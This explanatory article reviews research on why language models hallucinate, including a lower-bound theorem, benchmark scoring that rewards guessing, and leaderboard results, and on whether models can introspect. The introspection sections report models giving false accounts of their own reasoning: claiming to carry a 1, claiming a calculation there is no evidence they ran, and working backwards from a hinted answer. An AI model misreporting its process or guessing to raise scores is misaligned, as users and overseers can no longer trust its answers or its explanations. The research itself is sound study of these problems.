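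Let $V$ be the set of valid texts, $E$ the set of plausible errors, and $|V|$ and $|E|$ their sizes. The training text follows a distribution $p$ that contains no errors, and the model has learned a distribution $\hat{p}$. In the judging test, half the texts come from $p$ and half are errors drawn at random from $E$. The model accepts a text $x$ if $\hat{p}(x) > 1/|E|$, and $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ (for "is it valid") is the share it misjudges. The probability that a text the model writes is an error is $\mathrm{err}$. Then

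$$\mathrm{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The fraction $|V|/|E|$ is small when there are far more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, $\delta = |\hat{p}(T) - p(T)|$, is the difference between how often the model's output and the training text fall in $T$, the set of texts the model accepts.

The proof treats accepted errors and rejected valid texts separately. When the model accepts an error, it gives that error a probability above $1/|E|$, and that error has a $1/(2|E|)$ chance of appearing in the judging test. Each such mistake therefore adds at least twice as much to $\mathrm{err}$ as to $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$. If the valid texts that the model rejects make up a share $m$ of the training text, they add $m/2$ to $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$. By the definition of $\delta$, the model must then generate rejected texts with a probability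 of at least $m - \delta$. Valid texts account for at most $|V|/|E|$ of this, because each rejected text has a probability of at most $1/|E|$. The rest must be errors, and adding the two cases gives the inequality.

### A birthday the model has never seen

A more general form of the theorem covers questions and replaces $|V|/|E|$ with the worst ratio for any single question. A birthday question has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so the ratio is 2/364, or about 0.005.

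Suppose the training text always gives the right date for such questions, but the model has never seen this person's date. A calibrated model can then only give each date a probability of 1/365. That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects every date, including the right one, and misjudges half of the judging test. All of its own answers and all of the training text are among the rejected texts, so $\delta$ is zero. The theorem then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 0.005 = 0.995, and the true rate is 364/365, or about 0.997.

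Adding admissions of ignorance to the training text only partly reduces guessing. If "I don't know" appears in half of the texts about obscure birthdays, a calibrated model will decline to answer half the time and guess the other half, so it will still give a wrong answer about 50% of the time.

To turn this into an error rate over many questions, we need to know how often a question concerns a fact the model has never seen. Kalai and colleagues use an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher records 100 sightings and 20 of them are of species seen only that once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. In the same way, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, the singleton rate $\mathrm{sr}$, estimates the share of future questions about facts that never appeared. For $N$ training examples, with a probability of at least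 99%,

$$\mathrm{err} \;\geq\; \mathrm{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear once, a pretrained model should therefore get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The "about" matters for small samples. With a hundred million examples and $\delta = 0$, the formula gives 18%, but with one million it gives only 8%.

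The number of facts seen once indicates how many others the model never saw. The model's errors are not necessarily about the facts it saw once, since it may have memorised them. A procedure that memorised everything in its training data and guessed the rest would have an error rate close to $\mathrm{sr}$, and Kalai and colleagues prove that an efficient, calibrated method can achieve such a rate. Country capitals appear many times in any large body of text, so the bound for them is close to zero, and models rarely get them wrong.

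### Why only base models have to err

The result for birthdays assumes that the facts follow no pattern, that each can be written in only one way, and that users ask about them in the same proportions as they appear in the training data. Kalai and colleagues call this last assumption unrealistic. They expect more errors when it does not hold, and also when the training text contains falsehoods.

The most important assumption is that $\delta$ is small. There is good reason to expect this after pretraining, which penalises a model by $-\log \hat{p}(x)$ for each training text. If the model gave the accepted texts too little probability in total, multiplying their probabilities by the same factor and rescaling would lower the penalty. Kalai and colleagues show that $\delta$ equals the slope of the penalty with respect to that factor, so $\delta$ shrinks as training approaches a minimum.

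Nothing keeps $\delta$ small afterwards. Suppose a model answers every birthday question with "I don't know", although its training text always gave a date. All of its answers are accepted texts and none of the training text is, so $\delta = 1$. The right-hand side of the inequality is then negative, so the inequality allows any error rate, including this model's rate of zero. Kalai and colleagues also describe a system that has a calculator and a fixed database of questions and declines everything else. It never hallucinates, so hallucination results from fitting the distribution of text and is not inevitable for language models in general.

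A post-trained model that declines when it should is therefore badly calibrated in the theorem's sense, which concerns the probabilities of whole texts, but its stated confidence can still be perfectly calibrated. The features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that respond to unfamiliar names show that post-training can teach a model to decline.

Missing facts don't explain every hallucination. Other texts usually mention a published book or article several times, so few references should appear only once in the training data, yet models have often invented references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the network stores such facts less reliably than a database built from the same text would. They give a similar explanation for errors in letter counting. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials, because it processes the word as a few multi-letter tokens. DeepSeek-R1,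 which writes out its working, spelled the word and correctly counted one D.

In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues conclude that hallucinations can come from biased inference as well as from missing knowledge. They tested whether models could tell similar scientists apart, or respect an everyday constraint when an obvious shortcut suggested a different answer, and checked whether the models knew the relevant facts about the scientists. Their conclusion is compatible with the theorem, which only sets a minimum, but it means that filling gaps in the training data would not remove all the errors. In support of the theorem, Kalai and colleagues cite a 2026 empirical study by Miao and Kearns that largely confirmed the predicted relation between hallucination, facts seen once and calibration.

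### Tests that reward a guess

After pretraining, developers have many ways to reduce hallucination, so the theorem can't explain why it persists. Kalai and colleagues blame the way tests are scored. Most give one point for a right answer and none for anything else. If a model has a chance $p$ of being right, answering earns $p$ points on average and declining earns zero, so the model should answer however small $p$ is.

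"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines ten tests used by influential leaderboards, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine give no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades conversations on a scale of 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a fair response with factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6, while one that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4. A grader might treat "I don't know" as unhelpful and score it below a response with errors.

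Results from two OpenAI models show how this affects a ranking. Kalai and colleagues ran both models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, first without mentioning a scoring rule and then with an instruction to always make a best guess. The last column shows right answers minus wrong answers.

| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
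| GPT-5-mini, no rule stated | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |
| o4-mini, no rule stated | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% | −54.9 |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% | −59.1 |

In the first comparison, o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. GPT-5-mini had good reason to decline. When told to guess, it answered another 61.7% of the questions, but its accuracy rose by only 5.8 percentage points. About 9% of the extra answers were therefore right, compared with 43% of the answers it had given before.

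### A penalty that sets the threshold

The proposed remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and to tell the model how many. For a confidence threshold $t$, a right answer earns 1, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$. The expected score from answering is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive exactly when $p$ is above $t$. At $t = 0.75$, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 60% sure then expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 from answering and should decline, while one that is 80% sure expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 and should answer. (The 2025 paper gives the penalty at this threshold as 2, a slip that the *Nature* version corrects.)

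| Threshold $t$ | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% confidence | Expected score at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, and some national exams use them. Kalai and colleagues add a new element, which is to state the penalty in the prompt. They call this an open rubric. Without it, a model that often declines to answer will do better under some penalties and a model that usually guesses will do better under others, and developers will disagree about which penalty is fair. With an open rubric, one model can do best at every threshold by guessing when there is no penalty for errors and declining to answer uncertain questions when the penalty is high.

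OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, argues that adding a few tests of uncertainty will not be enough while the tests that dominate leaderboards still reward lucky guesses, so the scoring of those tests has to change. Giving a model search does not remove the problem, because guessing still raises its expected score when the search finds nothing.

### Four models under stated rules

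For the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues tested whether the way answers are scored affects the case for adopting a safeguard. With the safeguard, a model answers a SimpleQA question twice, then judges whether the two answers agree. It gives the first answer if they do and declines to answer if they don't. The table shows average scores without and with the safeguard, from runs in February 2026.

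| Model | Accuracy, rule unstated | Penalty of 1, rule unstated | Accuracy, rule stated | Penalty of 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

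Under plain accuracy, the safeguard lowers every model's score, so a developer who watches accuracy would reject it. When the rule is stated, the safeguard raises every score, including those at penalties of 3 and 9. But the third column overstates the effect of an open rubric. When the rule required models to always answer, the researchers replaced the safeguard with a different prompt for picking the better of the two answers, and a second attempt would be expected to help. The second column shows that a penalty makes the safeguard worthwhile even if nobody tells the model about the penalty.

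Stating the rule has an effect of its own, which is clearest in the scores without the safeguard. With a penalty of 1, Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18. But the models adjusted too little. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard and would have done better by declining every question.

The experiment shows which product a developer should choose under each scoring rule. It doesn't train a model under different rules, so it can't show that accuracy scores caused the guessing. Developers could also cause guessing without any leaderboard if, for example, they reward a model more in training for defining malaria than for admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues also concede that tests with no stated rule are closer to ordinary use, since people rarely specify a threshold when they ask a question.

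### A leaderboard with a penalty

One public test has penalised wrong answers since November 2025. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, describe it in *AA-Omniscience*. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, science and the humanities. An automated system built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and removed the ambiguous and easy ones. Models answer without tools. The prompt tells them that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, but it doesn't state the penalty.

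A grading model sorts the responses into correct ($c$), partly correct ($p$), incorrect ($i$) and abstentions ($a$). The main score is

$$\text{Omniscience Index} = 100 \cdot \frac{c - i}{c + p + i + a}$$

which is the rule above with $t = 0.5$. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model didn't get right:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p + i + a}$$

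Of the 36 models in the first round, only three scored above zero. Claude Opus 4.1 led with 4.8. GPT-5 and Grok 4 were the most accurate, at 39%, but when GPT-5 didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer 81% of the time. This fits the account by Kalai and colleagues, because the prompt had removed the reason to guess, yet most models still guessed. Larger open models were more accurate but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates, so answering accurately and declining to guess seem to be separate abilities.

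Scores have since risen sharply. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results page for the original questions showed GPT-6 Astra leading with 44 by 5 September 2026. The company moved to a new version in October, and on 1 November its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) listed Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Figures marked ≈ in the table are calculated from the published figures using the two formulas.

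| Model | Version and date | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | v1, Nov 2025 | 36% | ≈31% | ≈49% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | v1, Nov 2025 | 39% | ≈39% | 64% | ≈0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | v1, Nov 2025 | 16% | ≈22% | 26% | ≈−6 |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | v1, Nov 2025 | 39% | ≈49% | 81% | ≈−10 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max effort) | v1, Sept 2026 | 67% | ≈24% | ≈73% | 43 |
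| Claude Fable 5.1 (max effort) | v1.1, Nov 2026 | 68% | ≈22% | ≈69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | v1.1, Nov 2026 | ≈59% | ≈5% | 11% | 54 |

Version 1.1 drops questions that had become too easy, and Artificial Analysis warns that most models score lower on it for that reason alone. Claude Fable 5.1 scored three points higher on it, so no fixed correction can convert scores from one version to the other.

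In version 1, Claude Fable 5.1's 38-point lead over Claude Opus 4.1 comes mostly from knowledge. It answered 31 points more of the questions correctly and about 7 points fewer incorrectly. When it lacked the right answer, it was more likely than Claude Opus 4.1 to give a wrong one. This comparison is a little unfair to Claude Fable 5.1, because the questions it still misses may be those where it has a convincing false belief. Its answers were more reliable overall, because about 26% of those it gave were wrong, against 46% for Claude Opus 4.1.

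Gemini 4 Carbon declines to answer more often. It gets fewer questions right than Claude Fable 5.1, but it answers only about one in twenty wrongly. Which model is better depends on how much a wrong answer matters. If their behaviour stayed the same, Claude Fable 5.1 would score higher only if the penalty for a wrong answer were below about 0.5. At a penalty of 3, it would score about 2 and Gemini 4 Carbon about 45.

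These results show that a model can know a lot and still abstain often, but they can't show that the leaderboard caused this. Scoring has moved somewhat in the direction Kalai and colleagues wanted. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 uses the same net score of right minus wrong answers. In September 2026, AA-Omniscience was one of ten tests in Artificial Analysis' main index of model intelligence. The company's legal test now gives no credit for work that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other criterion.

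### A low hallucination rate without knowledge

MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest hallucination rate on the September page, at 1%. In May, Artificial Analysis (2026) had given it a score of −1 and noted that it declines most questions. Together, the two figures imply that it got at most about 1% of the questions right. GPT-5 got 39% right but scored about −10 under the same rule. MiniCPM5-1B's predecessor, MiniCPM-V 4.6 1.3B, scored −85 (Artificial Analysis, 2026), so it answered at least 85% of the questions incorrectly. Nearly all of the improvement must have come from declining more questions, because the new model got almost none right.

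Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that MiniCPM5-2B, a slightly larger model from the same family, attempted 29% of the questions and got 8% of all questions right. Its hallucination rate of 22% is lower than that of most leading models in 2025, but only about 28% of its attempts were correct. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, it should have attempted only questions on which it had a better than even chance of being right, so it still guessed far too often.

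Jackson and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in their score, since a program that refused every question would have got 0 and ranked fourth in the first round. They suggest a possible penalty of half a point, which would reward knowledge more but still leave such a program at 0. The hallucination rate is more easily misread and should be reported with the accuracy, because it leaves out right answers. Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 4% but did not reach the top three by score. With so few errors, that is possible only if it got fewer than half of the questions right.

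### Training a model to decline

Questions with a known answer test only part of a model's ability to abstain, because other questions have no answer, rest on a false premise or leave out essential information. AbstentionBench, which Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues released in June 2025, tested 20 models on 20 datasets of such questions. Larger models were hardly better at declining to answer than smaller ones. Training for reasoning made models worse at it by 24% on average, and they got worse even on the mathematics and science questions that this training covers. A carefully written prompt helped but did not solve the problem.

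We would expect this if models guess because of how they are rewarded. Reinforcement learning with checkable answers typically rewards a right answer and gives nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know", so it has the same flaw as the tests. The models in AbstentionBench are now well over a year old, and reasoning does not necessarily produce the effect. GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI released two months after AbstentionBench, declined 63% of the SimpleQA questions without being told to.

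Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward itself. They used the reward with a Brier penalty described earlier, $R = z - (c - z)^2$, where $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $c$ is the stated confidence. If the answer has a chance $p$ of being right, an honest model states $c = p$ and expects to earn

$$p - p(1-p) = p^2$$

This rises with $p$, so the model also scores best by giving the answer most likely to be right. Some scoring rules that reward honest confidence lack this property. If the penalty were the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the outcome, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. The model would do better to give an absurd answer with 0% confidence, which would score exactly 0.

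The reward is closely related to the open rubric. Kalai and colleagues give an equivalent form of their rule in which a right answer earns 1, declining earns $t$ and a wrong answer earns 0. Subtracting $t$ from each makes these $1-t$, 0 and $-t$. Now suppose that a user answers or declines on the model's behalf by comparing its stated confidence with the threshold. The model then answers at every threshold below $c$, and its average score over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is

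$$\int_0^c (z - t)\,dt = zc - \frac{c^2}{2} = \frac{R}{2}$$

Training on $R$ is therefore the same as training on every penalty at once, and the user can choose one later. But it teaches the model to attach a number to its answer, so the application still has to turn a low number into a refusal.

Damani and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse, while their method improved it without lowering accuracy, including on tasks outside the training data. Better calibration is not enough for good abstention, because a model can also raise its reward by moving its usual confidence towards its average accuracy, without learning which answers are less likely to be right. If its confidence ranks answers poorly, a confidence threshold will withhold right answers almost as often as wrong ones.

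## Whether a model can report how it reached an answer

A model can answer correctly and then give a false account of how it reached the answer. Anthropic researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered 95. Asked how it got that, it said it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. But the researchers had traced two paths in the model's computation, one for the sum's rough size and one for its last digit, and neither carries a 1. They traced the sum again within this conversation and found the same features, so the chat format had not switched the model to column addition.

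Column addition does give 95, so the reply justifies the answer well and is wrong only about what the network did.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a more troubling case, where the false account appears in the written working itself. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, the researchers found features for the intermediate step it described, the square root of 64. When they asked for the cosine of a large number, which Claude can't easily calculate, it sometimes claimed to have run a calculation, but they found no evidence of one. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards, choosing intermediate steps that led to the hinted number.

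The model may have done a calculation even though the researchers found no trace of one. Anthropic acknowledges that its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts. The evidence that the model worked backward from a hint is stronger, because the researchers could see the hint shaping its steps.

### Why the explanation and the calculation differ

Anthropic suggests, as an untested possibility, that Claude's explanation of how it adds doesn't match its method because it learned the two differently. Claude learned to explain sums by imitating explanations that people wrote, which usually describe carrying. Its ability to add in a single pass came from training that adjusted its weights until it produced the right answers, without any text specifying which method to use.

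Geiping (2026) argues more generally in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* that standard training never shows a model its own internal states, so the model has no examples from which to learn to report them. At best it picks up indirect associations. On this view, Claude's answer about carrying is expected, because training never compared its explanations with its circuits.

### What would count as introspection

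Suppose a newer model says that it combined a rough estimate with the last digit. That might be true, but the model could have learned this account from the web, since Anthropic published it in 2025. To show that a model can report how it reached an answer, its report must be correct and must also depend on the internal state it describes. An outside observer must not be able to infer that state equally well.

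Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, breaks the requirement into four criteria:

| Criterion | What it requires | A report that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The description is true | Claude's account of carrying the 1 |
| Grounding | A different internal state would have produced a different description | "I am a transformer-based language model", learned in training |
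| Internality | The state affects the description from inside the network, without passing through text the model has written | A model notices that its earlier replies were odd and concludes that someone has tampered with it |
| Metacognitive representation | The model registers the state before putting it into words | Researchers stimulate the concept of love, and the model completes "I am thinking about" with "love" |

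In the last example, the model may have had no information about its own state until it was choosing the final word. Lindsey accepts that this criterion is hard to test directly and does not claim to have shown that any model meets it.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, also require more than an accurate report based on internal states. A rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size could detect tampering reliably without representing anything about the network's processing. They reserve "introspection" for what they call second-order computation, in which one internal state represents something about another, and concede that they have no direct test for it. The disagreement below is therefore partly about what "introspection" means and partly about what the experiments found.

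### Predicting one's own answers

A model's claims about its behaviour are easier to check than its claims about its circuitry. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict properties of responses they had not yet given. In a typical question, they quoted the start of a sentence from Wikipedia and asked what the second character of the model's continuation would be. They also asked whether the model would answer with an even number, or whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. They then ran the model on the prompt itself and compared the result with its prediction. They did not allow written working, so the model couldn't write out its response first and read the property off it.

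Without special training, the models did about as well as they would have by always guessing the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then trained them on 30,000 such questions and tested them on kinds of task left out of the training. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

A model trained on examples of its own behaviour might learn its habits from them as an outsider would. To test this, the researchers trained GPT-4o on as many examples of Llama 3.1 70B's behaviour as Llama had been trained on. Llama still predicted its own behaviour better than GPT-4o did, by 17 percentage points, although GPT-4o was generally the more capable model. In another experiment, they changed a trained model's behaviour through further training that included no questions about itself. The model's predictions about itself followed the new behaviour rather than the old.

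The models' ability to predict their own outputs was narrow. Binder and colleagues could not get them to predict properties of long outputs such as stories, and the training did not help with related tasks such as coordinating with copies of the same model. Even after training, GPT-4o did not beat the guessing baseline when asked to predict the third word of its response.

The most likely mechanism, which Binder and colleagues propose, is self-simulation. The network computes the response it would give and then extracts the requested property in the same pass. As Singh and colleagues point out, an outsider can't do this from the prompt alone, but it requires only ordinary computation. Self-simulation also doesn't give the model access to the method it used to compute the response. A model could predict that its answer to 36 + 59 will be odd by computing 95 internally and checking whether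 it is odd, and still be unable to report accurately on the two paths that produced 95.

Geiping cites a 2025 study by Song and colleagues, which found that language models have no privileged access to their own knowledge of language. This doesn't directly contradict the Llama result, because the two studies tested different things. In another 2025 paper, Song and colleagues argue that beating one other model is too easy a test, and that a model should have to beat any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. Llama had a 17-point lead over a retrained GPT-4o, but some other method that takes little computation might have closed the gap.

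### The same test without training

Training on self-prediction might create an ability that ordinary models lack. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, therefore tested models as they were. They argue that earlier tests often fail to separate self-knowledge from general knowledge, or let a model simulate itself in text. Their 796 items cover four tasks:

- predicting a particular word of the model's own response
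- predicting its own choice in an ethical dilemma after step-by-step reasoning
- picking out which of several similar questions led to a given response
- guessing a secret word from clues that the same model wrote earlier

On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021; a difference this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time). The clue game contributes little to this result because nearly every model scored above 90% on it. Models that did well on one task often did not do well on another, which makes it less likely that they have a single, general ability to introspect.

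The ethical dilemmas gave the most striking result. The model states the probability that it will choose option A or B under three conditions: after reasoning step by step ($p$), as a prediction of what it would conclude after such reasoning ($p'$), and as an immediate answer ($p^*$). Naphade and colleagues compare these with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical:

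$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = p_A \ln\frac{p_A}{q_A} + p_B \ln\frac{p_B}{q_B}$$

If the model gives A a probability of 80% after reasoning, a prediction of 70% diverges from that by about 0.03 and an immediate answer of 50% by about 0.19. GPT-5.2's predictions were on average much closer to its reasoned answers than its immediate answers were. Naphade and colleagues conclude that the model can access its long-term behaviour without carrying it out.

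A simpler explanation is that asking a model to predict the outcome of careful reasoning may just produce a more considered quick answer. This would bring the prediction closer to the reasoned answer even if the model had no information about its own tendencies. The researchers' analysis of Qwen3-32B's internals gives some support to this explanation. The prediction prompt spread the model's attention more widely over the text, and they conjecture that this produces a broader analysis of the dilemma. Copying the attention pattern into the run for an immediate answer accounted for 23.9% of the shift in that model's preference. The paper also warrants some caution because its reference to the closest earlier study has a placeholder where the identifying number should be.

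### Reporting what drove a choice

An experiment by Plunkett and colleagues (2025) comes closer to testing whether a model can report how it reached an answer. Singh and colleagues describe it as the most carefully controlled positive result in this field. Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose on behalf of 100 imaginary people, each shopping for something different, such as a flat or a refrigerator. Each person cared about five attributes, with weights drawn at random between −100 and 100. The training examples showed choices that followed these weights but did not state the weights.

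In a separate conversation, the researchers asked each model how heavily it weighed each attribute. The reports had a correlation of 0.54 with the weights that drove GPT-4o's choices, and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. The models could not have guessed the weights from common sense, because the weights were random and the untrained models' reports were essentially unrelated to them (0.10 and −0.01). They also could not have inferred the weights from their own choices, which were in other conversations. After further training on examples of accurate reports, the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75 for choices outside that training. The models also got better at reporting preferences they had held before the experiment, from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70.

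Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that the first round of training may have stored a description of the preferences alongside the preferences themselves. The model would then report a stored fact about itself without monitoring any decision. Their method also concerns stable habits rather than a single calculation such as 36 + 59. But the result shows that a model's account of its reasons can be partly right even when the model can't have copied that account from human text.

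### Planting a concept

Lindsey changed a model's internal state to test whether the model's reports about that state depend on it. To get a vector for a word such as "dust", Lindsey recorded the model's activations after the prompt "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average activations for other words. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its network and asked whether it detected one. On some trials, Lindsey added the vector to the activations in one layer. Other researchers have used a similar method to raise or lower a model's stated confidence.

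A response counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought, identified the concept correctly, and did so before writing the word. The last condition matters because a model that has already written "dust" for no reason could infer from its own text that something is wrong.

Lindsey tested nine production models, from Claude Haiku 3 to Opus 4.1. Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network. Opus 4 did about as well, and the others did worse. None of the production models raised a false alarm in 100 trials without an injection, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. Models that had only been pretrained raised so many false alarms that their detections were uninformative, so the ability seems to depend on post-training.

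Lindsey also tested two simpler explanations. The first was that an injected vector might just push the model towards "yes", but the same vectors did not produce more yeses to unrelated questions that the model normally answers with no. The second was that the model might claim a detection because this lets it talk about the concept. When the prompt invited the model to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing, it still detected 18% of the injections.

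Failure was much more common than success. After an injection of "ocean", the model once denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm. When the model was asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without the explanation, 2 of 50 responses suggested introspection. Successful reports also included details that nobody could verify, such as that the thought seemed too intense, and Lindsey suspects the model may have made these up.

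Another of Lindsey's tests is closer to the questions people ordinarily ask about a model's answer. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's reply and then asked about it. The model normally answered that the word was an accident. When Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the activations from before the reply, the model answered that the word was intended. This suggests that the model uses its earlier activations to determine whether it intended a word. The claim of intent was still false, but unlike the explanation about carrying the 1, it depended on an internal state.

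### Detecting an injection or noticing something odd

In Lindsey's trials, "someone altered my activations" and "something unusual is going on" are always true together, so a report of an injection could reflect either. To separate them, Singh and colleagues added a third kind of trial, "gaslight", in which they left the activations alone but put a claim in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept. A model that can detect injections should report none on these trials.

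The experiment used open models because outsiders cannot access Claude's activations. When Gemma 3 27B's only options were to report an injection or report nothing, it reported an injection on none of the ordinary trials, 10.9% of trials with a real injection, and 48.5% of gaslight trials, which used a manipulated prompt. The manipulated prompt therefore triggered reports more than four times as often as a real injection did.

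They then offered the models "prompt manipulation" as a third option. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 70B with one of the two wordings they tried.

| What the researchers did | Answered "nothing" | Answered "injection" | Answered "prompt manipulation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected a concept | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Manipulated the prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

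Singh and colleagues count this as a failure because Llama gave the two labels about equally often after a real injection. That seems slightly harsh, because Llama's answers contained some information about the source. It answered "injection" more than twice as often after a real injection as after a manipulated prompt. But the rates varied widely between concepts, and with the other wording Llama did little better than chance.

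Llama also answered "nothing" on more than half of the gaslight trials, although the manipulation was in plain text, so Llama may be a poor stand-in for Claude Opus 4.1. The experiment exposes a gap in Lindsey's design, but it doesn't show how Opus 4.1 would do with three options.

Lindsey's own paper contains a partial reply. Lindsey injected a concept into a model while it read an unrelated sentence, and asked it to repeat the sentence and name the concept. All the models did substantially better than chance, so they do not simply mistake an injection for text. This doesn't show that they can tell whether the injection or the text made their state unusual. Lindsey allows that the mechanism may be shallow and specialised, and claims only a limited, functional form of awareness. Singh and colleagues don't claim that models lack the ability, and they accept that even a perfect score with three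 options would not prove second-order computation.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), whom Singh and colleagues cite, make a related criticism. They argue that models detect that something is wrong but can't tell which concept was injected, and often guess common words. Lindsey's 20% includes only correct identifications, so this can't fully explain Opus 4.1's results. However, some of Lindsey's other results do fit their account. Opus 4.1 also reported injections in 9 of 100 trials with random vectors that represent no concept, though these vectors had to be stronger.

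### Clues in the question

Researchers have also tested whether models can predict labels derived from their own activations. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026) gave models prompts that contradict a known fact, such as the claim that the capital of France is Rome. They measured how strongly Paris and Rome appeared in the activations across the layers and sorted the measurements into three classes. They then showed the model labeled examples and asked it to predict the class. They took success as a sign that the model can monitor its own beliefs.

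Singh and colleagues tried to predict the same classes by training simple classifiers on the input vectors for just two names, such as France and Rome, before any of the model's layers had processed them.

| Accuracy on three classes | Model's own prediction | Classifier that sees two names |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, true answer | 46% | 50% |
| Llama 3 70B, false answer | 54% | 55% |
| Gemma 3 27B, true answer | 48% | 57% |
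| Gemma 3 27B, false answer | 42% | 50% |

The classifiers learned from about 450 examples and the models from 30, so the comparison isn't a fair measure of skill. But it shows that the names alone are enough to reach the models' accuracy, perhaps because activations behave differently for common and rare names. The models may have used the same clue. Singh and colleagues also took a similar test by Ji-An and colleagues (2025) and replaced its labels with ones unrelated to the meaning of the text. The models' accuracy fell almost to what they would have scored by always giving the most common label.

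This objection doesn't apply to concept injection, where the text is the same with and without the injection. But it is a serious problem for any test that relies on a model's reports about its ordinary processing, because that processing is a response to the text.

### Training a model to report its internal state

Geiping responds to these difficulties by asking models questions about their internal states that have definite answers. In a mixture-of-experts language model, each layer contains many small feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. A researcher can ask such a model which expert layer 17 ranked highest for the word "cat", and then check the answer. In one of the models tested, each layer has 256 experts, so a random guess is right about 0.4% of the time. Geiping calls the ability to answer such questions proprioception, after the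 human sense of where the limbs are, and separates it from introspection because an observer can verify the reports.

Ordinary models have had no chance to learn to report which expert handles a word, so Geiping trained several open models to do it. Routing shifts as training changes the weights, so the correct answer for each training example came from the same run of the network that produced the model's reply. Geiping gave less weight to examples where the correct answer was the word's usual expert, so that the models would gain little by memorising which expert usually handles each word.

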